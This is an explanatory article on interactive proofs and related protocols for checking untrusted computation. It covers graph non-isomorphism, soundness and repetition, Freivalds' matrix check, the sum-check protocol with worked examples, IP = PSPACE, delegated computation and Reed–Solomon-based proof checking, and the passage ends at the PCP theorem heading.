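# Interactive proofs and random-oracle protocols for verifying claims without trust

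## What a verifier can learn from a prover it does not trust

In an interactive proof, a verifier checks a claim by putting random questions to the prover, the party making the claim. The prover may be lying, and it may have far more computing power than the verifier, whose time and memory are limited. After the questions, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. In a well-designed protocol, an honest prover can answer every question, while a prover with a false claim fails with a probability that the verifier can calculate in advance and bring as close to certainty as it likes by asking more questions.

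Interactive proofs come from complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems need. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) first defined them in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, and Babai (1985) independently defined a closely related kind of proof in *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*. Cryptographers have since built on the idea. Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, describes protocols that let an untrusted machine guarantee that it did a requested computation correctly.

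### The colour-blind verifier

Two balls match in size, weight and feel. The prover says that one is red and the other green. The verifier is colour-blind and sees no difference between them, so she holds one ball in each hand, shows them to the prover, and puts both hands behind her back. There she tosses a coin. On heads she swaps the balls, on tails she leaves them where they are. Then she brings her hands forward and asks whether she swapped. (*Zero Knowledge Proof in a Nutshell*, a short handout from Columbia University, uses this pair of balls.)

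If the balls differ in colour, the prover can see which hand holds the red one and answers correctly every time. If they are the same colour, he sees the same thing whether or not the verifier swapped them, so his answer matches the coin with probability 1/2 whatever rule he follows. A lying prover therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and twenty rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, which is 1 in 1,048,576. After twenty correct answers, the verifier has very strong evidence that the balls differ in colour, even though she has not seen the colours and still cannot tell which ball is red.

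The verifier has tested only whether the prover can tell the balls apart. If both were the same colour, a liar could still pass by spotting a scratch on one of them. To conclude that they differ in colour, she has to assume that they match in every other respect, and she cannot check that assumption by running more rounds. The coin also has to be fair and hidden from the prover. He could pass without telling the balls apart if he saw her swap them in a mirror behind her, or if he noticed that she swapped them every second time.

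### The same protocol for two graphs

Mathew (2011) tells the story with a red and a green apple, and uses it to introduce a mathematical problem about graphs. A graph here is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one produces the other. For example, four points joined in a row and four points joined in a star, with one point connected to each of the other three, both have three lines, but no renumbering turns the row into the star.

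For large graphs, a prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic much more easily than it can show that they are not. To show that they are, it gives the verifier the renumbering, which the verifier checks line by line. To show that they are not, it would have to rule out every renumbering, and there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them for just twenty points. Nobody knows a short written proof of non-isomorphism that works for all graphs, but *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, gives an interactive proof. When the prover claims that two graphs G₁ and G₂ on the same n points are not isomorphic, a single round goes as follows.

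1. The verifier tosses a coin to pick G₁ or G₂, chooses one of the n! renumberings uniformly at random, applies it to the chosen graph, and sends the result, H, to the prover.
2. The prover answers 1 or 2, naming the graph from which H came.
3. The verifier accepts if the answer matches its coin and rejects otherwise.

If the claim is true, H is isomorphic to exactly one of the two graphs. A prover with enough computing power can find out which one, by trying every renumbering if necessary, so it always passes.

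Now suppose the claim is false, so that some renumbering φ turns G₁ into G₂. Applying a random renumbering π to G₂ has the same effect as applying φ and then π to G₁. Since π is equally likely to be any of the n! renumberings, so is the combination of φ and π. The prover is therefore as likely to receive any given H on heads as on tails, so it answers correctly with probability 1/2, however it computes its answer.

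The verifier only tosses coins, relabels a graph and compares two digits, and it never solves the isomorphism problem itself.

### Completeness and soundness

Two properties make such a procedure a proof system. Completeness concerns true claims: an honest prover gets them accepted, always or with high probability. Soundness concerns false ones. The soundness error, written ε, is the largest probability with which any prover strategy can get a false claim accepted. In symbols, for every false claim x and every prover strategy P\*,

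Pr[the verifier accepts x after questioning P\*] ≤ ε.

One round of the graph protocol has ε = 1/2. This probability comes from the verifier's own coin tosses and requires no assumption about how honest or clever the prover is. As Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out, the verifier need not trust or even know the prover, so long as it trusts the randomness of those tosses.

That definition covers every false claim and every prover, so the soundness error ε measures the worst case. Suppose someone tests a verifier against a thousand different provers with false claims, and it rejects 999 of them but accepts the last one every time. Its average failure rate is one in a thousand, but its soundness error is 1, because any prover that finds the successful strategy can use it. A verifier that handles every false claim correctly except one, which some prover can always get it to accept, also has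 ε = 1. A dishonest prover may study the verifier's program and choose both the claim and the strategy to suit, so a low average failure rate over typical provers gives no protection against it.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) encounter this distinction in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, where they train neural networks as both prover and verifier. In their running example, a weak but trusted model checks whether code from a stronger, untrusted model meets its specification. Training usually minimises the expected loss, which is the average error over examples. This aims for a verifier that is usually right about new code, even if the prover can still fool it with some incorrect program. Minimising the worst-case loss aims for a verifier that has a low chance of being fooled whatever program the prover gives it, as soundness requires.

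Completeness requires much less, since one good prover strategy is enough. A rejection therefore does not prove that the claim is false. The two graphs may differ, and the prover may be bad at telling them apart.

### Lowering the error by repetition

An error of 1/2 is too high to be useful on its own, but repetition reduces it quickly. Suppose a prover making a false claim passes one round with probability at most ε. If the verifier runs k rounds with fresh coins and accepts only when the prover passes all of them, the error is at most ε^k. Each round's coins are independent of everything before them, so whatever the prover has learnt from earlier rounds, it still passes the next one with probability at most ε, and the bounds multiply. The argument fails if the verifier reuses its coins, because a prover that guessed them correctly once would keep passing.

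The exact error constant therefore matters little, and textbooks choose different ones. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, requires only that the verifier reject a false claim at least half the time, while Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, allow an error of 1/3. Repetition works for any ε below 1. With ε = 0.9, it takes 132 rounds to bring the error below one in a million, compared with 20 rounds for ε = 1/2.

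The rounds can run in parallel. In the version by Goldreich and colleagues, the verifier sends m relabelled graphs in one message, the prover returns m answers in another, and the error is at most 2⁻ᵐ. Arora and Barak note that running rounds in parallel also reduces the error for protocols in general, though this is harder to prove.

A verifier that demands a perfect score can reject an honest prover who makes occasional mistakes. A prover who sees colours but misspeaks once in fifty rounds has only a 67% chance of answering all twenty rounds correctly. If the verifier instead accepts at least 16 correct answers out of 20, this prover passes more than 99.99% of the time, while a liar passes about 0.6% of the time instead of once in a million. Running more rounds, with a pass mark set between the two provers' expected scores, makes both kinds of error less likely.

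### What randomness and interaction add to a written proof

A written proof is a fixed text that the reader checks line by line. The reader flips no coins and cannot accept a false claim if every step checks out. NP is the class of problems whose true claims all have written proofs that are short and quick to check. Graph isomorphism is in NP because a renumbering of the vertices that turns one graph into the other is such a proof. Goldwasser and colleagues compared written proofs to those in a book, and their interactive proofs to those a lecturer explains in class. A book's writer has to answer every possible question in advance, whereas a lecturer only has to answer the ones that come up.

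Conversation alone does not let a verifier check more than it could with a written proof. If the verifier tosses no coins, the prover can predict every question, write down the whole conversation beforehand and hand it over as a text. Arora and Barak prove that interactive proofs with such a verifier cover exactly NP.

Coin tosses don't help either if the verifier must never accept a false claim, whatever the tosses turn out to be. In that case, a single accepting conversation, written out together with the coin tosses, is an ordinary written proof of the claim. Goldreich states this result as a formal proposition. Checking more than written proofs allow therefore requires tolerating some chance of accepting a false claim.

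Interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim, however long the computation takes. This class of problems is called PSPACE, and the theorem is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is strictly larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. The theorem relies on using polynomials to check calculations, as described in "How random questions expose a false calculation".

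Anyone can check a written proof at any time, but a record of twenty correct answers about the balls convinces only the verifier who tossed the coins, since others can't rule out that she and the prover agreed on the swaps beforehand. A verifier who follows the rules also learns almost nothing beyond the truth of the claim, because she could have written the record herself. This observation led to zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that the claim holds, even to a verifier who breaks the rules. The graph protocol above probably falls short of that standard, as Goldreich and colleagues remark, because such a verifier could send a third graph of her own and learn from the answer which of the two it matches. They give a more elaborate version that prevents this.

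### Hidden coins and public coins

The hidden-coin trick dates from the start of the subject. In the first example in the 1985 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover claims that a number x is not a square modulo m. (It would be a square if some whole number, multiplied by itself, left the same remainder as x when divided by m.) In each round, the verifier squares a random number, multiplies the result by x if a hidden coin lands heads, and sends it to the prover. If x is not a square, a powerful prover can tell the two kinds of result apart and so work out how each coin landed. If x is a square, every result is a random square and the prover has to guess. The claim also has a short written proof, the prime factors of m, so the example did not yet show that interaction can verify claims without one.

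Babai's protocols, which he called Arthur–Merlin games, use no hidden coins. Arthur, the verifier, sends only random strings, and Merlin, the prover, sees every coin that Arthur has tossed. The graph protocol fails under this rule because Merlin can read the answer off the coin. Even so, Babai's model can prove the same claims as the model of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff. Goldwasser and Sipser proved this theorem, and *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), the journal version of the paper, reports it. In 1985 Goldwasser and colleagues had believed that their own model could prove strictly more.

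Arora and Barak explain how a verifier with public coins can check that two graphs are not isomorphic by turning the question into one about the size of a set. The set contains every graph isomorphic to G₁ or to G₂. If the two graphs have n vertices and no internal symmetries, the set has 2 × n! members when they are not isomorphic and n! when they are (graphs with symmetries need a small change to the definition). The prover therefore has to show that the set is large. The verifier openly picks a random function that maps graphs to short strings, picks a random target string, and asks for a member of the set that the function maps to the target. The prover returns one, along with the renumbering of vertices that shows it belongs to the set.

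A larger set is more likely to contain a member that hits the target. Let K be the claimed size, 2 × n!, and let p be K divided by the number of possible strings, which the verifier sets at between two and four times K. The probability that some member hits the target is at least 3p/4 if the set has size K, and at most p/2 if it has half that size. To distinguish the two cases, the verifier repeats the test and accepts if the fraction of successes exceeds a threshold between p/2 and 3p/4. Seeing the coins doesn't help the prover, because the two graphs determine the set before the verifier tosses any.

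### Statistical and computational soundness

The protocols so far have statistical soundness, meaning that the bound ε holds against every prover, however much computing power it has. When the two graphs are isomorphic, no amount of computation lets the prover recover the verifier's coin, because the message H contains no information about it.

Many practical protocols offer a weaker guarantee called computational soundness, under which the bound holds only against provers with limited computing power. Such a protocol is called an argument rather than a proof. Goldreich and colleagues describe fooling the verifier as "infeasible (not impossible)". Thaler explains that an argument allows "proofs" of false statements to exist, provided that finding one takes an exorbitant amount of computation.

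A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, for instance one of 256 bits. Suppose, for example, that a protocol makes the prover fix its answer by sending the answer's hash before it hears the question. There are more possible answers than 256-bit strings, so some different answers must share a hash. A prover that found two such answers could choose between them after hearing the question. The protocol is therefore safe only as long as nobody can find such a pair. Faster machines or a better algorithm could undo this guarantee, but not the guarantee of the graph protocol.

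The computing power an honest prover needs is separate from the power a cheating prover may have. A protocol can be sound against cheating provers with unlimited computing power even when an ordinary computer can run the honest prover.

### Three things called "oracle"

In computer science, an oracle is anything that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. Work on interactive proofs uses the word for three different things, and a reader who confuses them will expect the wrong guarantee.

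| Term | What a query returns | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Proof string | The symbol at one position of a long message | The prover, who fixes the whole message before it knows which positions the verifier will read |
| Random oracle | A random value for each new input, and the same value whenever that input comes up again | Chance; neither party has any influence |
| Outside oracle | The answer to a question that the computation passes on to something else | A black box such as a human judge or a database |

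A proof string comes from the untrusted prover, so the verifier has to assume that it may be entirely false. Protocols built on such strings are called interactive oracle proofs.

A random oracle is an idealised hash function. No real function behaves exactly like one, but assuming that one does makes it possible to analyse hash-based protocols. Goldwasser and colleagues connected random oracles with coin tosses as early as 1985, when they noted that anything an Arthur–Merlin game can prove also has a short written proof if both parties can consult a random oracle.

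An outside oracle differs from both because its answers have meaning and can be wrong without anybody lying. If the prover in the graph protocol is an ordinary computer that asks a black box whether two graphs are isomorphic, the black box is an outside oracle. So is a person whom a program asks which of two essays is better. A protocol that treats this person as an oracle can at best establish what the program outputs given the person's answers, not whether those answers are right.

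## How random questions expose a false calculation

To check a long calculation, the verifier turns it into polynomials, which are expressions built from variables and numbers by addition and multiplication, such as 3x² + 5xy. Two different polynomials of low degree take different values at almost every point, so checking a single random point usually exposes a wrong one. The graph protocol's method of asking the prover how a hidden coin landed doesn't help with a long calculation, because both parties know the inputs and can only disagree about the result.

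### Checking a matrix product

The simplest example involves matrices, which here are square tables of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B by the textbook method takes n³ multiplications. The fastest known method takes about n^2.37 steps but is not practical, according to Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023). Freivalds showed in 1977 that checking a product takes far fewer steps than computing it.

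Suppose a prover gives the verifier an n × n matrix C and claims that C = AB. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so only remainders after division by p count. The verifier picks a random number r from 0 to p − 1 and forms the column x = (1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹). It then computes Cx and A(Bx), and accepts if they are equal. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, and the verifier does this three times. For n = 1,000, that makes 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute AB by the standard method.

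In an example with p = 97, A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover's claimed product C has 51 as its last entry. If the verifier draws r = 10, then x = (1, 10). Modulo 97, A(Bx) is (45, 58) and Cx is (45, 68), so the verifier rejects. The results differ by r in the second entry, so every r except 0 would expose the error.

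In general, multiplying a row (c₁, c₂, …, cₙ) by x gives c₁ + c₂r + … + cₙrⁿ⁻¹, which is the value at r of a polynomial with the row's entries as coefficients. A wrong row gives a different polynomial from the correct row, and two different polynomials of degree n − 1 agree at no more than n − 1 points. The soundness error is therefore at most (n − 1)/p. (Freivalds himself chose every entry of x at random, which lowers it to 1/p.)

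If one of C's million entries is wrong, recomputing a randomly chosen entry finds the error with probability one in a million. Freivalds' check combines every entry into the result, so with n = 1,000 and a modulus near 10¹⁸, it misses the same error with probability below 10⁻¹⁵.

### Why different polynomials rarely agree

Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, agree at no more than d points. Their difference is zero wherever they agree, and it is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d, so it has at most d zeros. This holds modulo a prime because every non-zero number then has an inverse, which makes division possible. A number system with this property is called a field, and |F| denotes how many numbers the field F contains. The rule fails modulo 8, which is not prime, where x² − 1 has degree 2 but is zero at 1, 3, 5 and 7.

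The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends the rule to several variables. The total degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms, so 7x²y + 6y has total degree 3. In the form that Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, gives, the lemma concerns a non-zero polynomial q of total degree at most d and random points r₁, …, rₙ from a finite field F:

Pr[q(r₁, …, rₙ) = 0] ≤ d/|F|.

Applied to the difference of two polynomials, it bounds the probability that they agree at a random point.

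The proof removes one variable at a time. Let k be the highest power of the first variable in q, and let h be the polynomial in the other variables that multiplies this power. The total degree of h is at most d − k. If we first choose random values for the other variables, then h is zero with probability at most (d − k)/|F|, by the same lemma for fewer variables. If h is not zero, q becomes a polynomial of degree k in the first variable alone, and a random value for that variable makes q zero with probability at most k/|F|. The probability that q is zero is therefore at most (d − k)/|F| + k/|F| = d/|F|.

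### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds' verifier can do its whole check alone once it has C. Many calculations are too large for that, so the verifier needs the prover's help to reduce the claim to one it can check. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, by Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, introduced the technique behind the sum-check protocol, which does this for very long sums. Both parties know a polynomial g in v variables, and the prover claims to know the sum of its values over all 2ᵛ ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1.

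1. The prover states the sum.
2. The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up g over all 0/1 values of the others, and sends the resulting one-variable polynomial g₁(X).
3. The verifier checks that the degree of g₁ is no higher than it should be and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) equals the stated sum. If so, it sends back a random field element r₁.
4. The prover must now show that g₁(r₁) is the sum of g(r₁, x₂, …, xᵥ) over the remaining variables. This is a claim of the same kind with one variable fewer, so the two parties repeat steps 2 and 3 on it.
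5. After v rounds, every variable has a random value. The verifier computes g(r₁, …, rᵥ) itself and compares it with the value that the prover's last polynomial predicts.

An honest prover always passes. Suppose a dishonest prover must sum g(x, y, z) = xy + yz + 2xz modulo 97 over the eight inputs where x, y and z are each 0 or 1. The correct sum is 8, but the prover claims 9.

The honest first message would be 6X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 7. These add up to 8 instead of the claimed 9, which would expose the false claim immediately, so the prover sends 7X + 1, whose values 1 and 8 add up to 9. The verifier draws r₁ = 5. At 5, the prover's polynomial equals 36 and the honest one equals 31, so the prover now has to justify the false claim that the remaining sum is 36. It sends 16Y + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 26, which add up to 36.

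| Round | Honest polynomial | Liar's polynomial | Random point | Honest value | Liar's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6X + 1 | 7X + 1 | 5 | 31 | 36 |
| 2 | 11Y + 10 | 16Y + 10 | 3 | 43 | 58 |
| 3 | 13Z + 15 | 28Z + 15 | 2 | 41 | 71 |

After the last round, the prover is committed to g(5, 3, 2) = 71. The verifier computes 5 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 5 × 2 = 41 and rejects. To check the original sum directly, the verifier would have had to add up all the values. Instead, each lie forced the prover to tell another about a smaller sum, until only a single value of g was left to check.

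### How the liar can escape

A cheating prover escapes detection if the verifier randomly draws a point where the prover's polynomial agrees with the honest one. In this example, both polynomials are lines in every round, and two different lines modulo 97 meet at most once. The lines 7X + 1 and 6X + 1 meet at X = 0. If the verifier had drawn 0, both would have equalled 1, and the prover could have answered truthfully from then on and been accepted. Sending a different false line could have moved the meeting point but not added a second one. The prover's chance of escaping is therefore at most 1/97 in each round and at most 3/97, about 3.1%, over all three. For a polynomial over a field F with v variables and degree at most d in each, the bound is vd/|F|.

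A larger field reduces the chance that a false claim passes, without adding rounds. Thaler writes that practical systems often use fields with between 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶ elements. With 2¹²⁸ elements, the bound for this example falls from 3/97 to about one in 10³⁸. The protocol modulo 97 would have to be run 26 times to match that bound.

The order of the messages matters because a prover that knew in advance that r₁ would be 5 could have sent 49X + 77. Modulo 97, the values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 9, as the false claim requires, and its value at 5 is 31, which matches the honest polynomial. The prover could then have answered truthfully for the rest of the conversation.

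The degree check in step 3 is just as necessary. Modulo 97, X⁹⁶ equals 1 for every X except 0, so the polynomial 6X + 2 − X⁹⁶ agrees with the correct polynomial, 6X + 1, at 96 of the 97 points. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 7, which add up to the false total of 9. Without the degree check, a lying prover could send this polynomial and escape detection in the first round with probability 96/97.

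Because the protocol works modulo a prime, it verifies only the sum's remainder after division by that prime. Modulo 97, the numbers 8 and 105 are the same, so a verifier who wants the exact sum must choose a prime larger than any value the sum could have.

### What the verifier saves

With three variables, the saving is small, since the verifier evaluates g once instead of eight times. With 40 variables, adding the values directly would take about 1.1 trillion evaluations. If g has degree 1 in each variable, the verifier instead receives the claimed sum and 80 numbers, sends back at most 40 random numbers, and evaluates g once. The honest prover needs time proportional to 2ᵛ for v variables, but Thaler points out that this is only a constant factor more than computing the sum without proving it.

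The verifier sends only random numbers, so this is a public-coin protocol like Babai's. Until the last step, the verifier doesn't need to know g, only a limit on its degree in each variable. It can therefore run sum-check on a polynomial that it could not write down, provided it can obtain one value of it at the end.

### Turning logical formulas into polynomials

Sum-check works on sums of polynomials, and it became important because logical statements can be written as polynomials. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then AND(y, z) becomes yz, OR(y, z) becomes y + z − yz, and NOT y becomes 1 − y. These expressions give the same answers as the logical operations when the inputs are 0 or 1.

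For example, the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)" becomes

(a + b − ab)(1 − a + ac).

This equals 1 for the four 0/1 inputs that make the formula true and 0 for the other four, so its sum over all eight inputs counts the ways of making the formula true. It can also be evaluated at other numbers, where the formula has no meaning. At a = 2, b = 3 and c = 5, for example, it equals −9, or 88 modulo 97. The verifier needs such a value for its last check and can compute it because it has the whole formula. It could not do so if the formula consulted an outside oracle that answers only ordinary questions, a difficulty discussed in "Claims that depend on human judgement, and debate between two provers".

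Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables by brute force means checking 2ⁿ cases, and no known method does much better in general. With sum-check, the verifier's work grows only in proportion to the formula's length S, which counts every appearance of a variable. The soundness error, the chance that the verifier accepts a false count, is at most S/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field F used for the arithmetic. To get the exact count, the verifier can work modulo a prime larger than 2ⁿ, using numbers that still have only about n binary digits.

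A count of zero shows that no assignment makes the formula true. Nobody knows how to give a short written proof of this for every such formula, since the proof would somehow have to rule out all 2ⁿ assignments. Lund and colleagues used their technique to give interactive proofs for every problem in the polynomial-time hierarchy, a family of classes that includes NP and lies inside PSPACE.

### From counting to IP = PSPACE

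Shamir extended the method to all of PSPACE by working with formulas that contain "for every" and "there is", as in "for every y there is a z such that …". Any problem in PSPACE can be translated efficiently into the question of whether such a formula is true. In the polynomial, "for every y" becomes the product of the values at y = 0 and y = 1, and "there is a z" combines the values at z = 0 and z = 1 with the OR rule.

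Each of these steps can double the degree in the remaining variables. After 50 steps, the degree could exceed 2⁵⁰, and the prover's messages would be too long for the verifier to read. Shen's simpler version of the proof lowers the degree between steps by replacing y² with y, which has the same values at 0 and 1. The verifier checks each replacement at another random point.

Thaler gives another proof, based on matrix multiplication. A computer with s bits of memory can be in about 2ˢ different states. The proof uses a matrix with a row and a column for each state, and a 1 wherever a single step leads from the row's state to the column's state. A high enough power of this matrix shows whether the starting state ever leads to the accepting one, and that power can be computed by squaring repeatedly, about s times.

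Each entry of a squared matrix is a sum of products, so sum-check can verify the squarings one after another, working back from the final power to the original matrix. The prover sends a few numbers in each round, whereas Freivalds' check would require it to send every power in full. The verifier needs only one value of a polynomial that represents the original matrix, which it can compute quickly because a single step of a computer changes very little of the computer's memory.

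Both arguments show that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. The converse, that nothing outside PSPACE has one, is easier to prove. A computer can go through all possible conversations with the verifier, reusing the same memory for each, and calculate the best chance any prover has of getting the claim accepted. This may take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial memory.

These proofs require little computation from the verifier but an enormous amount from the honest prover. In the counting protocol, the prover's time grows like S² × 2ⁿ. In the matrix protocol, the prover has to work with all 2ˢ states, even if the computation reaches only a few. Even when the formula-based protocols are scaled down to easy problems, the honest prover still needs more than polynomial time. The matrix protocol's prover runs in polynomial time only if the memory s grows no faster than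 the logarithm of the input's length.

### A proof that an ordinary computer can give

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; conference version 2008) presents a protocol in which the prover needs only realistic computing power. It is meant for clients that send calculations to untrusted servers, as when a research project splits its work among volunteers' computers. The server should not have to do much more work than the calculation itself, and the client should do much less. The subtitle, "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", refers to the people without magic in the Harry Potter books, because the prover no longer needs to be an all-powerful Merlin. Soundness still holds against cheating provers with unlimited computing power.

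The protocol treats a calculation as a circuit, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. The gates are arranged in layers above the inputs, which form the bottom layer, and each gate takes its two numbers from the layer directly below. The prover first claims what the outputs are, and each stage of the protocol turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below. The last claim is about the inputs, which the verifier knows, so the verifier can check it directly.

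The protocol represents each layer by a polynomial. Suppose a layer has four gates, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the values 3, 5, 2 and 7. The polynomial

W(x, y) = 3(1 − x)(1 − y) + 5(1 − x)y + 2x(1 − y) + 7xy

gives the right value at each label, and it is the only polynomial with degree at most 1 in each variable that does so. If a prover changes the 7 to an 8, it adds xy to W, which changes the value at every point where neither x nor y is zero. Modulo 97, that is 9,216 of the 9,409 points.

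The verifier asks for the value of W at a random point of the whole field, where a change to any single gate almost always changes the answer. Thaler warns against the common misunderstanding that the verifier picks a random gate and checks whether the prover computed it correctly. That method would catch one false gate among a million only once in a million attempts.

To connect neighbouring layers, let Wᵢ represent layer i, counting down from the outputs at layer 0. Let add(z, b, c) be 1 if gate z adds the values of gates b and c, and 0 otherwise, and define mult(z, b, c) in the same way for multiplication. Then

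Wᵢ(z) = Σ [ add(z, b, c) · (Wᵢ₊₁(b) + Wᵢ₊₁(c)) + mult(z, b, c) · Wᵢ₊₁(b) · Wᵢ₊₁(c) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates b and c in the layer below. For an actual gate z, only the term for its own two inputs survives. Replacing add and mult with polynomials that agree with them at all gate labels makes the equation hold at every point z in the field, and it now has the form that sum-check requires. One stage goes as follows.

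1. The prover claims a value for Wᵢ at a random point.
2. The two parties run sum-check on the equation. At the end, the verifier needs the values of Wᵢ₊₁ at two random points, b\* and c\*. It cannot compute these without evaluating the circuit.
3. The prover sends a one-variable polynomial q that is supposed to give the values of Wᵢ₊₁ along the straight line from b\* to c\*. The verifier uses the two end values, q(0) and q(1), to complete the sum-check.
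4. The verifier picks a random point on the line. The value of q there becomes the prover's claim for the next stage.

Steps 3 and 4 keep the number of claims from doubling at every layer, so the verifier has only one claim to carry down to the next. If the claim at one layer is false, the claim at the next layer is also false unless the prover is lucky with one of the random points.

### What the layer-by-layer protocol costs

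In the table, n is the length of the input, S is the number of gates and d is the circuit's depth, or number of layers. Poly(·) stands for some fixed power of the quantities in brackets, and the table omits constant factors. Thaler gives the improved figures for a circuit with one output and a regular wiring pattern.

| | Original protocol | After later improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Honest prover's time | poly(S) | S |
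| Verifier's time | n × poly(d, log S) | n + d log S |
| Communication | d × poly(log S) | d log S |
| Soundness error | d log S / \|F\| | d log S / \|F\| |

Suppose a circuit has 100 layers of 2²⁴ gates each, or about 1.7 billion gates. Besides the claimed outputs, the prover sends 169 numbers for each layer, or 16,900 altogether. At 16 bytes each, these numbers take up about 270 kilobytes. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance that the verifier accepts false outputs (the soundness error) is below 4 × 10⁻³⁵.

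The verifier's saving depends on the circuit's depth. A calculation that splits into many independent parts has a shallow circuit, so the verifier saves a lot of work. If every step needs the result of the one before, d is close to S, and checking may take as long as computing. For any problem solvable in polynomial time, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum obtain a verifier that needs very little memory, but its running time is only guaranteed to be polynomial, not near-linear as it can be for shallow circuits.

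The verifier also has no time to read the whole circuit, so it must work out the wiring from a short description. Repetitive circuits, such as those for multiplying matrices, have such a description. For an irregular circuit, the verifier can read the whole circuit once in advance and keep a short summary. In the original protocol, using this summary for more than one proof compromises soundness. Thaler describes a cryptographic alternative that the verifier can reuse for many inputs, but its soundness is only computational.

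Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler built the first working system from the protocol in 2012. By Thaler's account, a direct implementation of earlier general-purpose methods would have kept the prover busy for trillions of years, even on very short computations. Many later systems replace the verifier's random numbers with hashes. In 2025, researchers attacked a hashed version of the layer-by-layer protocol (see "When real hash functions fail to behave like random oracles").

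The last check causes a different problem when the verifier does not have the input. For example, a prover may claim to know some long input for which the circuit outputs 1. The verifier needs that input to evaluate the bottom layer, so the prover has to send all of it, which makes the proof at least as long as the input. ZKProof (2020), a post from a zero-knowledge proof standards initiative, notes strong evidence that no interactive proof can avoid this length for NP statements in general. Instead, the prover can send a short commitment, which fixes the input without revealing it, and then prove the one value the verifier needs. The proof can then be much shorter than the input, but it becomes an argument, which is sound only as long as the prover cannot break the commitment.

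## Interactive oracle proofs and how to check a proof without reading all of it

The verifiers in the last section skip most of the calculation but still read every message in full. That is impractical when the proof is a record of a computation with a million steps or more. A verifier needs to read only a few hundred numbers from such a record if the prover first rewrites it so that a single false step causes errors in a large share of it.

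### Why spot checks miss one false step

Suppose a record has a million steps, each of which should follow from the one before by a fixed rule. A liar can reach a false result by breaking the rule at just one step. A verifier that checks 40 steps at random has a 40 in a million chance, or 0.004%, of finding that step. It would need to check half the record to have an even chance.

In general, if a fraction δ of the positions is bad, one random look misses with probability 1 − δ, and t independent looks all miss with probability

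(1 − δ)ᵗ.

If δ is one in a million, 40 looks will almost certainly all miss. If δ is 1/2, they all miss with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. The verifier therefore gains far more from a larger δ than from extra looks.

### Spreading the error with a code

An error-correcting code turns messages into longer strings, so that any two different messages become strings that differ in many places. Engineers use these codes to repair damaged transmissions. Proof systems mostly use Reed–Solomon codes, which *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) describes as among the most studied codes. To encode k numbers, the prover finds the one polynomial of degree below k that takes those values at k agreed points, then writes down its values at n points. The ratio k/n is the code's rate.

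For example, the message 1, 3, 7 gives the polynomial X² + X + 1, and the message 1, 3, 9 gives 2X² + 1. The table shows their values modulo 97 at eight points.

| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for 1, 3, 7 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 21 | 31 | 43 | 57 |
| Code for 1, 3, 9 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 19 | 33 | 51 | 73 | 2 |

The messages differ in one of three numbers, and the strings differ in six of eight. Two different polynomials of degree below k agree at no more than k − 1 points, so their strings differ in at least n − k + 1 of the n positions. If n is twice k, that is more than half.

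The verifier has no correct string with which to compare the prover's, so it needs a test that it can run on the prover's string alone. For this, the prover turns the rule of the computation into an equation between polynomials. Say that each entry of the record should be the square of the previous entry, plus 1. The prover assigns the a entries to the points 1, g, g², …, gᵃ⁻¹, for a number g whose powers up to there are all different. Multiplying a point by g then moves on to the next entry. Let F be the polynomial of degree below a that passes through the record, and let Z be a polynomial of degree a − 1 that is zero exactly at the starting points of the a − 1 steps. If every step is right, F(gX) − F(X)² − 1 is zero at all those points, so it is a multiple of Z:

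F(gX) − F(X)² − 1 = B(X) · Z(X).

The prover writes out the values of F and B at 4a other points, chosen so that gx is among them whenever x is. The verifier picks one of these points, x, reads F(x), F(gx) and B(x), computes Z(x) from a short formula, and checks the equation.

If even one step is false, the left side is not zero at that step's starting point, while the right side is, whatever B may be. The two sides are then different polynomials of degree at most 2a − 2, so they agree at fewer than 2a of the 4a points. One false step in a million has become a failure at more than half of four million positions. Forty checks read 120 numbers and miss it with probability below 2⁻⁴⁰. (Similar equations tie the first entry to the input and the last one to the claimed result.)

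These checks depend on the strings coming from polynomials of low degree. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could fill the string for F with any numbers, compute each value of B by dividing by Z(x), and pass every check. The verifier therefore also needs a proximity test, which establishes that a string agrees with some low-degree polynomial at most of its positions. Establishing agreement at every position would require reading the whole string, but a few errors do little harm because random queries rarely land on them.

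### The PCP theorem

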